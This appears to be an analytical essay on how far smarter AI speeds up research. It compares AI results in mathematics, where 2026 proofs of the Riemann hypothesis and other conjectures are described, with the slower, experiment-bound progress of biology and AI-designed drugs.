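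So AI was good at searching for improvements when each attempt was cheap and quickly received a reliable score, but experiments in biology seldom meet either condition. Running the 150 attempts five at a time takes 30 rounds, which need only 15 hours of training. Thirty rounds would take about seven months if each were a week-long cell experiment, and 15 years if each were a six-month animal study. A laboratory with enough money could run all 150 at once, but then no attempt could build on the results of another. A virtual biologist would need to succeed in far fewer rounds, which would require the judgement that the agents lacked in the test of unpublished papers.

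### Help in the laboratory

The evidence from physical laboratories is thinner. In 2025 the organisation Active Site ran a randomised trial of whether AI helped beginners with laboratory work, and found no clear difference. One possible reason is that laboratory skill is "tacit", meaning that people learn it by doing and can't get it from written instructions. Another is that the 2025 models often gave participants wrong advice, which Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) found when they reviewed the conversations for *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* They also found that 2026 models did better on the same kind of question.

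That makes the trial weaker evidence for a lasting limit. A cleverer adviser would help beginners who fail because the advice is wrong, but may not help much if they fail because they can't handle the equipment. The trial is also little evidence of what AI could do for an experienced biologist, who would notice some of the bad advice.

A virtual biologist would also have to decide which experiment to do next. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) tests this skill with 20 tasks built from the records of real drug and genomics projects. In each task, the AI saw everything the laboratory knew at that point in the project and had to choose the next step. Biologists checked the tasks, and each answer was marked on 20 to 22 criteria based on what the laboratory actually decided.

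GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The other three models scored between 18% and 30%. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. By adding a one-sentence hint, Reilly and colleagues showed that the models already had the knowledge they needed. The models had again lacked the judgement to see which part of it mattered.

The marking may be too harsh, because a laboratory's decision isn't always the best one and a model could lose marks for a sensible alternative. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November, introduces a test of the easier skill, consisting of 100 routine tasks in reading raw laboratory data.

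Astra took a median of five minutes per decision and Opus 5.5 took 35. If the experiment itself takes a week, that difference is about 0.3% of the total time, so making the right choice matters far more than making it quickly. Suppose a project needs ten successful week-long experiments in sequence. A scientist who chooses correctly half the time will need about 20 weeks, one who is right 90% of the time will need about 11, and one who is always right will still need ten.

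### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

Scientists have been connecting computers to laboratory robots for more than two decades, so that the computer can choose an experiment, see the result and choose another. In *Functional Genomic Hypothesis Generation and Experimentation by a Robot Scientist*, Ross King and colleagues (2004) made one of the few direct comparisons of ways to choose experiments, using a system that tried to work out what certain yeast genes do. Choosing the most informative experiments cut the cost threefold compared with always running the cheapest one, and a hundredfold compared with choosing at random. But the system did only about as well as people, and each round had to wait for yeast to grow.

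Chemistry can be faster. In *A Mobile Robotic Chemist* (2020), Benjamin Burger and colleagues describe a robot that searched for better mixtures for producing hydrogen from water using light. It ran 688 experiments in eight days, in batches of 16, with a new batch about every four and a half hours. The best mixture was six times as active as the ones it started with. The program that chose the experiments had no built-in knowledge of chemistry and used a statistical method that balanced promising mixtures against untested ones. The sixfold gain is measured from the starting mixtures, so it doesn't show how much came from choosing experiments well and how much from running them around the clock.

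Language models can now choose which experiments to run. In early 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory to look for cheaper ways of making proteins outside living cells. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the cost by 40% compared with the best earlier recipe. The result is useful, but with about 6,000 mixtures per round on average, a simpler program using the same laboratory might also have found much of the saving. The comparison with an earlier recipe can't rule that out.

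### Separating intelligence from experiments

Of the 2026 tests, METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* comes closest to measuring what Amodei calls the marginal returns to intelligence. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, randomly assigned people either Claude Opus 4.6 or the stronger Fable 5 and asked them to speed up a program that trains AI models. People with Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast, needing about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight.

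This is good evidence that a better model can help a lot, at least on a short task with a clear score. But it was a pilot study, and METR counted only hours of active human work. If people also spent time waiting for the program to run, then by Amdahl's law the whole job sped up by a factor of less than 1.8.

Writing for Epoch AI, Ho and Whitfill ask how much faster AI research would go with a million AIs better than the best human researchers. They think the existing data are too weak to answer this and that new experiments are the best way forward. A useful test would vary both the model and the number of experiments the model may run. The table shows three possible results, with invented figures for the share of research problems solved.

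| | 10 experiments per problem | 100 experiments per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 20% | 40% |
| Stronger model, if intelligence can replace experiments | 50% | 60% |
| Stronger model, if it needs many experiments to be useful | 22% | 80% |
| Stronger model, if intelligence adds little | 22% | 42% |

The second row would strongly support Amodei, because the stronger model does more with 10 experiments than the weaker one does with 100. The third row would still support him if a country of geniuses could build enough laboratories. The last row would count against him, particularly if the result held for several generations of models.

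The 2026 tests on computers fit the last row worst. An agent that abandons a good idea after one bad test, with most of its money unspent, would benefit more from better judgement than from more experiments. Its failure is a reason to doubt that powerful AI had arrived by mid-2026, but it also suggests that returns to intelligence in that field are still high. Evidence for low returns would be an AI that chose its experiments as well as anyone could, used all of them, and still needed as many rounds as human scientists do. None of these tests found that, but the models weren't good enough to reach that point.

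The tests also cannot show what a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner would achieve over ten years, because they lasted only hours or days. The weaknesses they found may soon disappear. For example, Kirgis and colleagues supported their findings with an Epoch AI study in which leading models failed to improve at a complex board game after 30 attempts. But Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that three newer models, including Fable 5.2, improved substantially in ten attempts.

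A test like the one in the table would take longest in biology, where the result matters most to Amodei's prediction. Ten one-month rounds would take most of a year. Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026 and had replaced it with Fable 5.2 by November, so the models tested would be out of date long before the test ended.

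## What AI has changed in working science

Working science is a less controlled test, because nobody assigns the models at random, but the problems are much harder. Fields also differ widely in how much they depend on experiments, so their results can be compared. If Amodei is right about what limits intelligence, AI should have achieved most in the fields where those limits are weakest.

The limits on returns to intelligence are weakest in mathematics and theoretical computer science. A proof needs no cells, patients or accelerators, so anyone with a new idea can start trying it at once. Computers can also check the result. In Lean, the best-known system for this, an author writes a proof as code, including the small steps a journal article would skip. Lean accepts the proof only if every step follows from fixed rules.

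### Three conjectures

In the autumn of 2026, AI proved three of the most famous conjectures in these fields, all with Lean versions.

| Conjecture | Open since | Who proved it | What people contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique Games Conjecture | 2002 | An internal OpenAI model, October | The question, and perhaps little else |
| Riemann hypothesis | 1859 | Levent Alpöge and Claude, November | Expert direction over months |
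| VP ≠ VNP | 1979 | Claude and an OpenAI model, November | In Claude's case, help with presentation |

The Unique Games Conjecture is about problems like colouring a map where each border has a rule that lets one country's colour determine its neighbour's. Some maps have a colouring that obeys 99% of the rules, while on others no colouring obeys more than 1%. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, telling these two kinds of map apart is at least as hard as a huge class of problems for which nobody knows a fast method. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) explains that if the conjecture is true, even slightly beating the standard approximation is just as hard for many optimisation problems.

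His wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She told him that the AI had invented a "completely new bizarre code" and that the paper was so badly written that nobody could read it without AI help.

Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists rushed out their own result after hearing rumours of the AI proof. The Chinese account, 虎嗅网's *7年心血恐被AI抢先，数学家带两名中国博士生，3天赶出95页论文* (2026), says that one of them, Dor Minzer of MIT, had spent seven years on related problems. He and two doctoral students had proved a weaker version of the conjecture and expected to spend months writing it up. They posted 95 pages three days after hearing the rumour, and OpenAI's stronger result appeared three weeks later.

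VP ≠ VNP concerns two formulas for a square table of numbers. If the table has a and b in its top row and c and d below, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each formula combines about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ products. The minus signs allow a shortcut that computes the determinant in a few thousand steps. Leslie Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no comparable shortcut if a computer may only add and multiply. According to Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture?* (2026), the proof doesn't settle the more famous question of P versus NP because ordinary computers can manipulate zeros and ones in other ways, so more shortcuts may be possible.

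*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal version of Claude found the proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean code. OpenAI released a proof about four hours later. A Chinese newspaper report, *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026), describes the two proofs as similar in some of their ideas but different at key steps. This resembles the near-simultaneous discoveries in the history of CRISPR and suggests that any sufficiently capable model could by then have proved the theorem, although the release times don't show when each model found its proof.

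### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to x can stray from a standard estimate. OpenAI's October release included a proof that the error is at most roughly x^(7/8). For x = 10²⁴, below which there are about 1.8 × 10²² primes, that bound is 10²¹. The Riemann hypothesis implies a bound of roughly the square root of x, or 10¹², which is a billion times smaller.

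Claude's first attempt at the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about where a certain function equals zero, failed. In August a member of staff at Anthropic simply asked an unreleased version to try. It didn't prove the hypothesis, but it did prove that at least 67.2% of the function's zeros are where Riemann expected. Mathematicians had raised the proven share from about a third in 1974 to 41.6% in 2020.

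The successful attempt involved much more human direction. Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, worked with Claude repeatedly over several months. In a statement quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says he had the idea of combining two methods that worked together in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to the right place to try them. After that, he says, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". His timeline begins on 6 October, when OpenAI announced a related result, and ends on 16 November with a proof of a more general version of the hypothesis.

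It is hard to say how much Alpöge's guidance mattered. Claude had failed in August with almost no direction, but by November it also had OpenAI's October results to build on, and Anthropic may have been using a better model. Few people expected either company to succeed so soon. A week before the announcement, the forecast on the prediction site Metaculus was still 2035.

Checking the proof, which is 17 million lines of Lean code, took a day. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026), written by the volunteers who maintain Lean's main library of mathematics, reports that dozens of people compiled the code and that several independently written programs checked it. Two further tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis and not something easier.

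### What the proofs say about returns to intelligence

These results are the best evidence so far that the marginal returns to intelligence can be very high. Mathematicians had worked on the problems for decades with the same axioms and libraries, and nobody discovered new data or built a new instrument in 2026. The main changes were in the AI models and the computing power behind them, and three conjectures were resolved within two months. Amodei's definition of powerful AI includes proving unsolved theorems, so AI had met that part of the definition by the autumn.

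The work was also cheap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced results on hundreds of open problems besides Unique Games. According to Dent (2026), in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, OpenAI said most of them came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count 372 problems and put the average computing time at three hours, which they very roughly price at $100 to $1,000 per result. The model had tried about 4,000 problems. If the failures cost as much as the successes, each result cost about $1,100 to $11,000 including the failures, which is less than many research groups spend in a month.

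By the same figures, about nine in ten of the problems remained unsolved, so returns are limited even here. Some might be solved with more computing time. Leech and colleagues infer that the October result on primes took far more than three hours, because OpenAI said the standard procedure had not produced it.

They also give two examples of how quickly AI can build one result on another. Four other papers in the release cite the result on primes, and the solution to a problem about equations in fractions depends on two more new theorems from the same release. The later results depend on the earlier ones, but with hardly any of the waiting that slows down a chain of biological discoveries.

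Human understanding is falling behind. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) notes that written versions of Alpöge's proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which would take 34 years to read at 20 pages a day. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) cites two mathematicians, Kevin Buzzard, who said "we don't even know why the theorem is true", and Terence Tao, who wants his profession to give less credit for finding proofs and more for explaining them.

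Understanding is therefore a new limit on any use of the results that depends on people. Aaronson knows of no direct practical use for any of the October papers, but expects that mathematicians who understood the ideas would find some. AI might find them first, as it has already begun to cite its own theorems. It matters more for Amodei's purposes that a proof is finished once somebody has checked it, whereas a new drug at that stage has only just been discovered.

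### Why AlphaFold worked

Biology's closest equivalent to these results is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A protein is a string of amino acids that folds up, and its folded shape determines what it can stick to. Finding a single shape in the laboratory could take a doctoral student years. In July 2021 DeepMind released predictions for nearly every protein in the human body. A structural biologist told Transformer, for its August 2026 article on AI and cancer, that everything he had been working on was "just … done".

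Transformer attributes the success to three things. DeepMind had a huge, clean dataset, the Protein Data Bank, where scientists had deposited measured shapes since 1971. It knew exactly what the system had to produce, a three-dimensional shape. And biologists already had ways to check the answers, including a blind contest, held since 1994, in which teams predicted shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published.

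AlphaFold learned from about 170,000 protein structures that scientists had already spent decades measuring. For each one, somebody had to grow, purify and examine a protein. AlphaFold used the resulting data far better than people could, but it doesn't show that an AI could have done without those experiments.

Most diseases lack all three advantages. There is no "Cancer Data Bank", as Transformer puts it, and a treatment could be anything from a small molecule to a living cell. Cancer is also more than 200 diseases, and a tumour's chemical signals travel through the blood and affect organs it hasn't reached. Old records are often unusable because the important variables are missing or are in paper notebooks. A few conditions, such as sickle cell anaemia, are caused by a single faulty molecule, but heart disease and Alzheimer's aren't.

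Measuring what is inside a cell usually kills it, so researchers get snapshots of a tumour and can't watch it evolve. AI has already eased this problem slightly. In *AI After Drug Development*, Mahajan describes how the company Recursion used to stain cells with dyes, which generally meant killing them first. It found that its AI models did just as well with plain microscope images, so it dropped the dyes and can now follow living cells for weeks. But researchers still have to wait for the cells to change in real time.

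Mahajan, who works for a company that applies AI to cancer treatment, thinks diseases also differ in how many "knobs" biology offers for controlling them. Bacteria have machinery that human cells lack, and some antibiotics work by blocking it. A cancer cell is nearly identical to the patient's other cells and evolves resistance to whatever attacks it. If he is right, some of the difficulty comes from the disease itself and would remain even for an AI with perfect data.

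### Drugs designed with AI

According to Transformer, no drug that its makers described as discovered by AI had reached the market as of August 2026, although more than $70 billion had gone into AI for the life sciences between 2020 and 2024. Amodei wrote on social media that month that saying AI will cure cancer had become a cliché, and that the fairest criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". Three months later, he told investors that cancer would be a relic within a decade.

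*How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?* (Jayatunga et al., 2024) counted 75 AI-designed drugs that had entered clinical trials by the end of 2023. Of the 24 that had completed Phase I, 21 succeeded, or 88%, compared with 47% for drugs in general. In Phase II, four of ten succeeded, or 40%, compared with 28% for drugs in general.

The Phase I figure is impressive and fits the more recent finding about small companies that use AI. It suggests that AI helps chemists design molecules that the body tolerates. The Phase II sample is too small to support much of a conclusion. With four successes in ten, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%.

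Rentosertib, developed by Insilico Medicine for a fatal scarring of the lungs, is one of the most advanced drugs for which AI chose both the target and the molecule. Insilico took only about 18 months to get from a target to a candidate for human trials. In a Phase II trial of 71 patients, published in 2025, people on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while those on the placebo lost 20. The result is promising, but the trial was small, and the company still has to find out whether patients on the drug live longer.

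Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill owned by Takeda, is further along. Takeda reported in December 2025 that the pill had succeeded in two Phase III trials. Chemists found it with heavy use of physics-based simulations and some machine learning, so whether it counts as an AI drug depends on the definition. Transformer objects to a looser use of the label by people who said in August that AI was now discovering cancer vaccines. They meant a Moderna vaccine that machine learning had helped to develop, but its first human trial predates ChatGPT.

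AI may be more valuable later in drug development. Mahajan says researchers very rarely lack interesting ideas for drugs, and that the problem is the cost of testing them. He puts the failure rate for cancer drugs at 95%. His company hopes to reduce it to 70% by predicting which patients will respond to a drug, which would produce six times as many successes from the same number of candidates. Another company, Artera AI, has already won FDA approval for a test that predicts which men with prostate cancer will benefit from a hormone-blocking treatment. Artera built the test entirely from samples left over from other companies' Phase III trials. This is an example of getting more from existing data, though the samples from many old trials were thrown away.

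### More ideas than laboratories can test

The best survey of how scientists use AI, *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), also suggests that ideas are no longer the main problem. Google, Google DeepMind and the research group MIT FutureTech looked at 15 million interactions with Google's Gemini models and at 2,690 specialised scientific models, and surveyed 637 researchers in the United States and Britain. Gamble (2026) interviewed Mihai Codreanu, the Google economist who co-led the study, in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*.

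The researchers said AI saved them about seven hours a week. But 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research in the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Nearly a quarter named physical experiments or data collection as their constraint, rising to about a third in the physical sciences and engineering.

Saving seven hours a week is useful but far from a tenfold speed-up. Someone who does a 40-hour week's work in 33 hours is working about 1.2 times as fast. Nearly half of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output, which reduces their speed-up to 1.15 times or less.

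People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 experiment by METR, experienced programmers believed that AI had made them 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The models have improved a great deal since then, but the survey's figure of seven hours could be wrong by a similar margin. Scientists' reports of what they are waiting for are more reliable, because they know whether they have a growing backlog of untested ideas. Their reports of the cause are less so, since cuts to research funding would also leave laboratories with more hypotheses than they could test.

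Google's records of 15 million conversations can show what scientists ask Gemini to do, but not whether a discovery followed or how scientists use other companies' models. Google also sells Gemini, so the reported time savings warrant some caution. The reported backlog is a little more credible because it is less flattering to AI.

A backlog matters only if it contains good ideas. Codreanu suspects that many are worth testing, but says the study didn't assess their quality. As with drug candidates, a longer list helps only if somebody can pick out the better ones. There is some reason for concern about that, because about half of the respondents said AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, though most said it had made their field more ambitious.

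### Faster laboratories without smarter AI

The biologist Ran Blekhman is more pessimistic than Codreanu. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, he argues that AI speeds up reading, analysis and hypothesis generation, which rarely hold up a project. Winning a grant takes 12 to 18 months, breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and approvals and contracts take months more. He applies Amdahl's law to a project in which reading and thinking up hypotheses take 5% of the time, so speeding them up barely shortens the project. The 5% is an illustration, and an AI that designed better experiments would also save time in the other 95% by avoiding some failures.

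His best example is Capable, a company that says its laboratory can go from designing a drug with AI to experimental data within 24 hours. The AI that designs drugs is only one of the laboratory's six parts. Much of the speed comes from having its own mice, protocols regulators have approved in advance, and vets on standby.

Blekhman takes this as evidence that AI doesn't solve the real bottlenecks. It also supports Amodei's view, because much of the waiting was due to queues and paperwork that a determined company could remove. A country of geniuses could presumably organise a laboratory at least as well, but a test that finishes within a day can't detect effects that take longer to appear.

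Robin, a system from the non-profit FutureHouse, offers another example of how laboratories reshape an AI's ideas. It proposed a possible treatment for a common cause of blindness after reading and analysing in hours what would take people weeks or months. A reader who commented on Blekhman's essay points out that the laboratory replaced the retinal cells in Robin's experimental design with a standard cell line that was quicker to obtain. The reader also suggests testing a few of an AI's low-ranked ideas alongside its top-ranked ones and comparing how often each kind works, to check whether the ranking is any good.

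### Why the fields differ

Mathematics and medicine differ in more than their need for experiments. A proof is also easier to check than a treatment, mathematicians have written their knowledge down more precisely, and a drug takes years to go through trials however it was discovered. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, and comparing more kinds of work helps to distinguish between them.

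| Work | Wait for a result | How people check it | AI's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving theorems | Almost none | Exactly, by machine | Famous conjectures proved |
| Improving a small AI model's measured behaviour | Half an hour | A fairly reliable score | Beat the best human proposals |
| Open-ended AI research | Minutes to hours | Expert judgement | Two papers, both rejected |
| Predicting protein shapes | None, once the data exist | Comparison with measured shapes | Very accurate for most proteins |
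| Treating disease | Years | Clinical trials | No AI-discovered drug on the market by August 2026 |

Waiting for experiments can't be the whole explanation. Agents did badly at open-ended AI research, which involves little waiting, but did much better when they had a reliable score to guide them. Easy checking also helps in training, because a model can practise on problems whose answers a computer can check. Yudkowsky, in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to make AI "very good at anything you can definitely test".

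Mathematicians can check an AI's proof with a program, but biologists usually have to wait for an experiment, which is the only way to check a predicted drug effect. Errors in biology therefore last much longer. OpenAI withdrew three of its October papers and repaired 14 within days, whereas doctors needed a four-year trial to learn that sodium fluoride didn't protect bones.

Training data matter too, and protein design shows this most clearly because the laboratory work is similar in every case. Mahajan considers BindCraft, an AI tool for designing proteins that stick to a chosen target, transformative for well-studied targets, but he accepts that it may fail for proteins nobody has characterised. A lack of data limits AI less in mathematics, because a model can generate new proofs and have a computer check them, producing as much reliable data as its computing power allows, while biologists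 have to produce theirs in a laboratory.

No AI-designed drug has reached the market, and the length of drug trials is enough to explain why. The first molecule its developers described as AI-designed entered a human trial in January 2020. Drugs take an average of ten and a half years to get from first human trial to approval, so one that started then would be approved in mid-2030. Unless a drug had been so good that regulators rushed it through, we would expect no approvals yet, whether AI had tripled the success rate or left it unchanged.

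Phase II results will be more informative and will come sooner. Drugs developed with AI should fail there much less often than others if AI understands disease better than people do, but about as often if it mostly provides better molecules while the biology of disease stays poorly understood. Telling a true success rate of 40% from the usual 28% would take about 116 completed Phase II programmes, whereas Jayatunga and colleagues had ten.
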